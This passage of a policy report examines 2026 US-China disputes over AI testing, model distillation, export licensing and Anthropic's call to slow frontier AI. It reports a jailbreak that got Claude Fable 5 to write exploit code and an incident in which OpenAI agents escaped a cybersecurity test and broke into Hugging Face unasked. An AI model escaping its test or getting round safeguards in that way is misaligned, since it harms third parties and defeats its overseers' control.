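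DeepSeek's own tests had shown V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI attributed the difference to the choice of benchmarks. It had committed to its list in advance, including private tasks that DeepSeek had not reported on. Measuring the lag in months has a safety use, though it also sounds like scoring a race. If the best American models can break into computer networks today, the lag suggests when criminals may have a free model that can do it too.

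CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the Beijing company's model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. However, the model refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

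The GLM-5.2 assessment also shows how defensible technical choices can favour one side. CAISI switched off the American companies' outer safety filters for the capability tests, to see the most their models could do, and switched them on for the security and safeguard tests, because the public uses those models with the filters on. Both choices made the American models look better. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any protections Z.ai may add to its service, and warned that tests of the service might give different results. This choice is also defensible, since anyone can run GLM-5.2 the same way.

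### The distillation advisory

In 2026 American officials also examined how Chinese companies had built their models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce them independently. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones.

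OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation early in the year, and in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology chief, took up the accusation in a memo. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argued that distilled models lose the originals' guardrails and let foreign companies undercut American ones. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the claims a "slanderous smear", The Peninsula reported.

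On September 8 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They alleged that the companies had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from.

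The agencies gave more detail than such advisories usually contain, but published little of the evidence behind it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they inferred the Chinese government's awareness without documenting it. Some of the dates are also wrong or badly explained. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not for the original R1, which came out in January 2025. These errors do not refute the general accusation, but they are a reason to want the underlying records.

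### When a security finding is also a commercial complaint

There is a good security argument against distillation. If someone keeps asking an American chatbot how to build a cyberweapon, the company can refuse and close the account. Once a rival copies that skill into an open-weight model, neither protection works, because users can run the model themselves and strip its safeguards. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 helps with exploits suggests that the danger is real.

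In the advisory's summary, however, the agencies emphasised that distillation shortened Chinese companies' development times, reduced their costs and threatened "U.S. technological leadership". They disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million. They also advised American companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

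The two motives are hard to separate because the same facts support both. A cheap Chinese model with copied skills is a security problem if it helps criminals and a commercial problem if it attracts customers, and closing the distillers' accounts would address both. Comparing how officials treat rival and friendly developers can help distinguish the motives. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also an open-weight model whose safeguards users can remove, but the advisory concerned only companies based in China. This suggests that officials were more concerned about rivals than about open weights, although they might reasonably worry more about a developer that answers to Beijing.

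The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) mixed the two concerns even more openly. In November 2026 it warned that Chinese models might behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and complained that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers wanted. Its recommendations begin with "Build the American Alternative" and only then turn to finding out which Chinese models Americans are running.

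### Beijing's reply

China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory within a day and said Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", in the translation by AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The full statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), said that the United States was using its security agencies to serve "certain companies and capital", and that American companies imposed unfair terms on users, including broad geographic restrictions. The ministry offered talks but threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

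The charge about the security agencies has merit, because breaking a company's terms of use is normally a matter for that company and its lawyers, and here three security agencies took up the complaint. "Monopoly" is an exaggeration, since several American companies compete with one another and the advisory did not ban any Chinese model. Beijing's own block on ChatGPT weakens the complaint about geographic restrictions.

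The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models. That comparison is weak where the Chinese developers have published their weights and allowed others to build on them, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not done with their leading models. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* makes a better comparison, with the American companies' own use of other people's writing. They face many lawsuits over training data they did not license.

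Beijing has not given a detailed rebuttal. In July, when the accusation concerned Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that there was any evidence of distillation while maintaining that everyone does it, as Georgetown University's translators noted in their introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). In the same statement, the ministry cited the "extremely short interval" between Chinese and American releases as a sign of Chinese ability. It did not mention CAISI's estimate of eight months.

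None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Earlier, during peer review of its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek had denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples but acknowledged that its training data from the web probably included text written by other models.

In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products. Officials cited DeepSeek's servers in China and the risk that Beijing could obtain sensitive data (Chan, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry said Washington was using national security "as a cover for suppression and containment" (Global Times, *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems*, 2026). A government is entitled to choose its own software, and Beijing had made a similar choice when it told state-funded data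 centres to buy domestic chips.

### China's own testing rules

China requires more testing before release than the United States does. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. A technical standard of February 2024 listed 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Companies had to keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a model that refused everything would fail. A national standard replaced this one in November 2025.

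Chinese regulators require models to uphold "core socialist values", so an answer that lowers a model's score on CAISI's political tests may help it win approval in China. The results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, fit this explanation. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. American buyers have good reason to care about such answers, but the answers are mostly a sign of censorship and do not show that a model is technically unsafe.

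Chinese authorities have also turned their attention to the dangers that worry Western safety researchers. The third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines first published in 2024, came out in September 2026. It covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks by leading models and AI that improves itself, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The researcher Gabriel Wagner told reporters that Beijing and Anthropic's chief executive had "more common ground than people might assume".

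Beijing does not object to governments testing AI. In its statements of July, September and October 2026, it attacked the sanctions, accusations and bans that American officials proposed or imposed, but did not dispute CAISI's right to run tests. This suggests that it objects mainly to what a rival does with the results. Tolerating the tests has so far required little of Beijing, though, because CAISI can download open weights without anyone's consent. Evaluators working inside a Chinese company would need permission, and China's domestic rules are no evidence that Beijing would give it.

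### The network of safety institutes

The US launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and publishes recommended practices for testing models, as NIST notes.

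China was not a founder, which gives some support to the charge that it was excluded from rule-making. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks alongside the United States a year earlier, but it did not yet have an equivalent body to send. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing universities and research institutes, appeared only in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the association as a way for foreigners to work with China on catastrophic risks even as the two powers compete.

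China has so far been the subject of joint testing rather than a participant in it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on a joint test of the Chinese model by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders. The two institutes did not list a Chinese partner. Washington and Beijing have not announced that either will accept the other's test results. Their most concrete project by October was an American proposal, which Chan mentions, to notify each other of security incidents.

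## Licensing: the 2025 AI Diffusion rule and the 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Buyers could ignore CAISI's warnings about Chinese models, but a licence refusal is binding. The US government has twice tried to license advanced AI for reasons that included safety, first through the 2025 AI Diffusion rule, which covered most of the world, and then through a 2026 letter to Anthropic. Both measures made licensing depend heavily on nationality.

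### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration announced the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. Companies would need a licence to send advanced chips to any country, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. They would also need one to export a closed model's weights, which the developer keeps secret, if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover weights that a developer had already published.

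Exceptions to the licence requirement divided the world into what commentators called three tiers:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits.
- Well over 100 other countries, including Poland, Israel, Switzerland, India and Singapore, had quotas.
- China, Russia, Iran and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal.

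The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the quotas in units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A middle-tier country could import 790 million units from 2025 through 2027. Nvidia's H100 chip has a rating of 15,824, so the quota came to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips.

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the quota. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its quota, and a company that met American security standards could apply to buy up to 320,000 chips over the period.

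BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the rule's purpose as protecting "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". A White House fact sheet warned more specifically that powerful AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. The security standards also served safety directly by helping to protect model weights from theft. But the fact sheet also said that the world's AI should run on "American rails", which is a commercial and strategic aim.

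The quota was poorly suited to preventing dangerous models. An H100 in a well-run data centre performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 50,000 of them would reach the rule's own threshold for controlled weights in

10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 million seconds,

or about 58 days. A middle-tier country that put all its chips in one place could therefore have trained a model powerful enough for Washington to control. It would have found it much harder to keep up with American companies, which were planning data centres several times as large. The quota would have done more to preserve a lead than to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

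The exception for allied countries did not apply to a company if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside those countries, according to the legal summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. A Chinese-owned data centre in Germany could not use the exception, however good its security.

### Objections from Beijing and from American allies

China's Commerce Ministry responded the same day, accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security, ignoring American industry's objections and interfering in other countries' normal trade with China. The last complaint was new and largely accurate, since the rule made a third country's access to chips depend partly on whether it kept them from Chinese companies.

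Countries in the middle tier had their own objections. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so a company could have bought chips freely for a data centre in Germany but not for one across the border in Poland, a NATO ally. Two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries unsure of their supply would turn to China.

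The rule's compliance date was May 15, 2025, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. BIS said that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS, which had written the rule, thus accepted the middle-tier countries' main complaint, although under a new president who had political reasons to criticise the old one. It conceded nothing to China, which stayed under separate export controls.

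The Commerce Department later considered another worldwide system. A draft that leaked in March 2026 would have set conditions based mainly on how many chips a buyer wanted, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Orders below 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest conditions. Projects above 200,000 chips would have required security assurances from the host government and a "matching investment" in American AI from the buyer.

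The first condition has a plausible safety purpose, but the second, investment in American companies, does not make a foreign data centre safer. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said the draft's breadth raised concerns that Washington wanted "negotiation leverage with allies". The US government withdrew the draft on March 13.

### Anthropic's models go dark

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners that defend computer systems.

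Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also builds its own models, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). About a day later, at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world.

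The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, the company switched off both models for everyone.

In his letter, Lutnick warned of possible misuse by foreign intelligence services, according to SBS Star's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only orally. The company argued that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt" new releases.

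Staff from Anthropic and the Commerce Department met on June 15 to look for a solution. On June 26 the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for its tests.

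Anthropic also reported that every other model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese product, and the order did little to prevent the misuse that prompted it. But Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Officials may also have worried that the technique could lead to a more serious jailbreak.

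### The official explanation

When Lutnick announced the end of the order, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In July Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, gave a reason closer to safety. He told Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep its AI lead*, that Washington did not want cyberattacks on its own critical infrastructure "or the critical infrastructure of our allies".

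Helberg's explanation fits the Amazon report but not the terms of the order, which shut out the allies' defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet the order made no exception for British nationals.

The order may not have been mainly about China. A press report linked it to China, but the White House did not confirm the link, and an Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not mentioned China in their discussions, according to *All the news about Anthropic's new AI fight with the White House* (2026). Anthropic already refused to serve users in China, so the order took away access mostly from people in friendly countries. Rasser says some observers would call the June order retaliation, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company sought limits on military use of its models. He does not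 rely on that theory, and nobody has published proof of it.

### Reactions abroad

Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported the end of the order without comment. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an opinion piece by Chinese academics in the state newspaper China Daily, was more critical. It compared the order to Cold War tactics and called such controls "both naive and futile". Anthropic's result for Kimi K2.7 gives some support to the claim that they are futile.

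The dispute also alarmed parts of Europe, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban*. In Nigeria, News Times' *No longer a fable, not a myth either* (2026) predicted a divide in access to the most advanced AI. *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Swiss-based monitor Global Trade Alert, classed the order as "certainly harmful" to foreign commercial interests.

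The order showed that a foreign company could lose an American model overnight for reasons it could neither see nor correct. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way once a customer has downloaded it. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) therefore expected the order to help Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the opposite of what an official worried about American leadership would want.

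### Licences based on risk and on nationality

Risk-based licensing decisions depend on what a model can do or how well the applicant protects it, while nationality-based decisions depend on which country the applicant is from. Nationality can be relevant to risk, since Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. But an applicant can't change its nationality the way it can fix a weak safeguard.

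By this test, the June order confirmed the charge of unequal rules. The jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American criminal, but the order did not restrict Americans. The inequality had little practical effect at first because Anthropic shut everyone out, but on June 26 only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

Export law provides a more innocent explanation for the order's use of nationality. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. An official who wanted to stop a dangerous product quickly, and had no clear power to recall it from Americans, might have used this law because it was available. It is doubtful that the law applied, since, as Rasser notes, a foreigner who sends a question to a model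 on an American server does not take the software out of the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order on June 23. The legal explanation weakens the inference that officials wanted to discriminate, but foreigners lost access under the order regardless of motive.

The order is weak evidence for the charge that AI safety proposals are meant to freeze an American lead, because it treated Britain and China alike and deprived an American company of its customers.

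### A licence modelled on aviation

In the week of the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay calling for a different kind of licence. He compared advanced models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before airlines can fly them. Under his proposal, an independent tester would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and the automation of AI research, which could worsen the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risk, but it could not use this power for other purposes. The law would also have to guard against political favouritism.

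Washington licenses aircraft separately for safety and for export. The Federal Aviation Administration applies safety standards to Boeing and to its European rival Airbus, while the Commerce Department controls exports. In 2025, during a trade dispute, Commerce suspended licences to supply engine technology to the Chinese aircraft maker COMAC, then restored them about five weeks later. The suspension was not a finding that the engines were unsafe. In its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, however, Commerce used export licensing to address a safety problem.

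| Measure | What triggers the requirement | Who has an advantage | What an applicant must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule, 2025 | Exporting advanced chips or the most powerful closed weights | Companies based in 18 allied countries | Elsewhere, stay within a quota or meet security standards |
| Draft chip rule, March 2026 | Number of chips | Small buyers | Disclose plans; for the largest projects, also invest in the United States |
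| Order on Anthropic, June 2026 | Access by a foreign person | Americans | No published standard |
| Amodei's proposal, June 2026 | Computing power used in training | Developers below the threshold | Pass independent tests for four risks |

A licence looks like safety regulation when the government publishes the standard, applies it to its own citizens and approves applicants who fix their faults, but it looks like rationing when it comes with quotas, payments and exemptions for friendly countries. The Diffusion rule had features of both. A company in Poland could get more chips by improving its security, but it had to do so only because it was in Poland. The rule's classes of states also resembled those in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

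Amodei's testing proposal has most of the features of safety regulation, and China's own filing rules also require approval before release. But in the same essay he calls for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and "deny [the AI supply chain] to adversaries". He credits export controls on China with much of America's lead and wants to tighten them. He hopes the whole world will eventually join the coalition, but a Chinese official reading the essay would find safety licensing and export controls in the same programme.

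Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University made this connection within days. Their paper, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), argues that Amodei limits safety to America's borders because he would ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use. He does draw that line, citing foreign threats such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the scholars omit his proposal to make all such weapons subject to courts or senior human overseers. They also reverse the meaning of his call for stronger checks on AI companies, presenting it as a request to give companies a larger role in governance.

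### Regulatory capture

The Fudan scholars' commercial argument is stronger. Anthropic already pays for extensive safety testing, so a law requiring it would cost the company little and its smaller rivals a great deal. American critics call this regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing this through "fear-mongering". After the June order Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same word and said that Amodei had reaped what he sowed. The Ars Technica article cites a Financial Times count in which Anthropic used words about risk, regulation or restrictions about eight times as often as OpenAI in 2026. The count measures how much the company talks about danger, not whether it is sincere.

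This is the domestic version of the charge of freezing a lead, with small companies in place of poorer countries. Much depends on the threshold, and Amodei's essay gives no figure for it. A high threshold would spare university laboratories and most start-ups but still cover the largest open-weight developers. They would have a particular difficulty, because a government cannot reverse the release of weights that thousands of people have copied. That is a sound safety reason for testing such models before release, and the testing would also help Anthropic, which sells closed models.

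Rasser thinks the critics have the danger backwards. In June the government shut down one company's product because of another technology company's unpublished findings, and he regards such decisions as capture already. The same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. It objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, including cyber defenders and "global partners", according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

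Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with its own emergency powers, protection against capture and the same procedure for every developer. He also wants allied governments to recognise one another's reviews. Such an agency would answer most complaints Europeans could make about the June order. Chinese developers would still have no say in the standards unless Washington extended recognition beyond its allies.

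## Slowing AI: Amodei's pacing proposal and Beijing's reply, 2026

On September 12, 2026, three months after calling for aviation-style licences, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that the whole industry must slow down to give safety work time to catch up with its models' growing abilities. He hoped that China would eventually take part. In the meantime, he wanted Washington to keep chips and American models away from Chinese companies so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. His Chinese critics focused on that condition.

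### Why Amodei changed his mind

According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Amodei thought as recently as January that a slowdown was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He also saw little point in the pause others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

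Two developments changed Amodei's mind. First, AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which developers call recursive self-improvement, and this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

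Under Amodei's pacing proposal, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

### The three steps

1. Embedded evaluators: every leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and gave METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, as an example.
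2. Coordination among democracies: leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so he wanted the government to grant limited exemptions.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to Radio France Internationale's Chinese service (RFI). Letting outsiders watch a company train its models exposes valuable secrets, so the commitment is some evidence of sincerity, though Puel considers it modest.

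### The American lead as a condition

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as writing that pacing should be "limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slowed by more than that lead, Amodei argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

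According to RFI's translation, Amodei proposed that the United States keep the lead by refusing to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and by cracking down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also called on it to act against unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries, and on AI companies to protect their models' weights better against theft.

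Some arithmetic shows why he wanted to slow China as well as America. Suppose that American companies are L months ahead. They slow to a fraction r of their normal speed, while Chinese companies advance at a fraction c of that same speed. The lead then lasts

L ÷ (c − r) months,

and during that time the slowdown delays American models by

L × (1 − r) ÷ (c − r) months.

CAISI estimated in May that the American lead was about eight months. If American companies went at half speed and Chinese ones at full speed, the lead would run out after 16 months and safety researchers would have gained eight months, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. If chip controls held Chinese companies to three-quarters speed, the lead would last 32 months and the researchers would gain 16. The calculation assumes constant speeds and ignores copying. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American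 models, an American slowdown would slow them too.

If both countries slowed equally, the American lead would never shrink. A Chinese negotiator could therefore object even to an agreement that imposed identical obligations.

Amodei wrote that his measures, if companies and the government carried them out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period when he expected AI to matter most in geopolitics. He denied that this would make cooperation with China harder, arguing that it would give democracies leverage and so make an agreement more likely. But leverage normally works by offering to ease pressure in return for concessions, and he did not say what China could concede to get the chips. Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that if Beijing thought an overwhelming American lead was about to become permanent, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt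 American AI work while it still could.

Anthropic had also called for the restrictions before the plan they were supposed to support. In a May paper about AI leadership in 2028, it urged democracies to secure a "commanding lead" through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. The company gave a safety reason even then, arguing that a large lead would avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" contest. A Chinese reader could still conclude that Anthropic would have wanted the restrictions with or without a slowdown.

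### Four levels of agreement with China

Amodei thought any deal with Beijing needed either extremely strong verification or a scope so narrow that cheating could not threaten a country's survival. He expected China to worry about American cheating too. RFI lists the four levels of agreement he distinguished, from easiest to hardest.

| Agreement | Amodei's estimate | His reasoning |
|---|---|---|
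| Ban clearly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Good chance | Bioterrorism harms everyone |
| Test models for grave risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Feasible, but hard to give the body real power | Either side might secretly use untested models, for example in its armed forces |
| Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Difficult but not impossible | Each side gives up little advantage for a large gain in safety |
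| Slow AI development across the board, or pause it | Very unlikely soon | A successful cheat could transform the balance of power |

Amodei compared the speed limit to SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks that began in 1969 and capped both sides' missiles while leaving each able to deter the other. But the superpowers had reached rough nuclear parity before they agreed to the caps, whereas he wanted any global pacing, at least in the near term, to protect the lead of the United States and its allies. The comparison leaves out this difference, which would matter a great deal in Beijing.

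### The ministries

The Foreign Ministry was the most authoritative body to respond, and its response was the mildest. When asked about the essay on September 14, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News.

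None of the five charges appears in his quoted words. "Confrontation" fairly describes a plan to widen a lead by holding a rival back. "Fearmongering" is less fair, because Amodei was reasoning from a real incident, even if his forecast about the internet was speculative. Guo did not acknowledge that Amodei had also called for cooperation with China. The ministry had a practical reason for restraint, since Xi was due to meet Trump in the United States ten days later.

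The Commerce Ministry's position is less clear. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), citing Global Times, says the ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". AP's report from the same day mentions only the ministry's answer to the distillation advisory, so the remark may belong to that dispute. If the ministry did mean the essay, it was accusing the United States of trying to freeze its lead, and it was treating one executive's opinion as American policy just after Trump had dismissed calls to slow down.

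### Global Times and its repeaters

Global Times made the accusation in full in a September 13 editorial, which conceded that Amodei's essay looked like a rational appeal for safety but called it a "Cold War playbook". According to the Reuters translation in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial said his real aim was to curb China's AI, uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". It thus accused him of trying both to freeze America's lead and to keep China out of rule-making.

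Beijing Daily (北京日报), the newspaper of the capital's Communist Party committee, carried the Chinese text the same day in a post titled *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The post credits Global Times, so it gave the editorial more readers without adding a separate opinion.

The editorial's claim about freezing a lead is accurate and, if anything, too mild, since Amodei hoped to widen the lead. The editorial also correctly lists his three restrictions and describes his plan to hold China back first, then negotiate a joint slowdown with conditions.

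The charge of exclusion is partly right. Companies in democracies would write the first standards without China, and Chinese developers would face them later, once they were settled. But Amodei also suggested a global standards body through which the United States and China would both have their models tested. The editorial mentions neither this idea nor the embedded evaluators, so its readers would not learn that Amodei had accepted a burden for his own company. It also attributes the plan to a wish to protect Washington's hegemony, which blurs the difference between Anthropic and the US government, which opposed slowing down.

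The paper's own safety argument was that cutting China out of AI development would raise the risk of losing control of AI, but it did not explain how. One plausible way is that developers who no longer talk to each other repeat each other's mistakes. Amodei himself thought that sharing information about misbehaving models would help even without a treaty.

The Decoder, a technology news site, made the Cold War comparison before China did, using "Cold War playbook" in a headline about Amodei's June essay. Amodei invited the comparison again by citing SALT.

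On September 14, Global Times published a longer news report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which quotes Amodei's sentence about widening the lead in full. But it also says he described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". AP quotes his full phrase, "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". He was ranking China among autocracies, and the shortened quotation makes him seem to rank it above the United States.

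The experts in that report mostly questioned Amodei's commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains political weight and a higher valuation when people believe its technology will decide the future of civilisation. Some Americans had similar doubts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and asks why the industry should police itself.

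The charge of commercial self-interest is strongest against the curbs on distillation, which would directly protect Anthropic's products. It is weaker against pacing, which would delay those products, although the leading company may lose less than its competitors if everyone slows down. Even if Anthropic's motive were selfish, that would not mean the danger isn't real.

In Russia, Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) repeats the Global Times report almost word for word, including the shortened quotation. A week later, Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) republished another Global Times article, whose experts saw containment in both Amodei's call to slow down and House Speaker Mike Johnson's refusal to accept a moratorium. On that reasoning, no American proposal could count as evidence against an intent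 to contain China. One of the experts, Ma Jihua, did make a testable claim, that "no company will actually slow down" because each wanted only the others to do so.

### Other Chinese views

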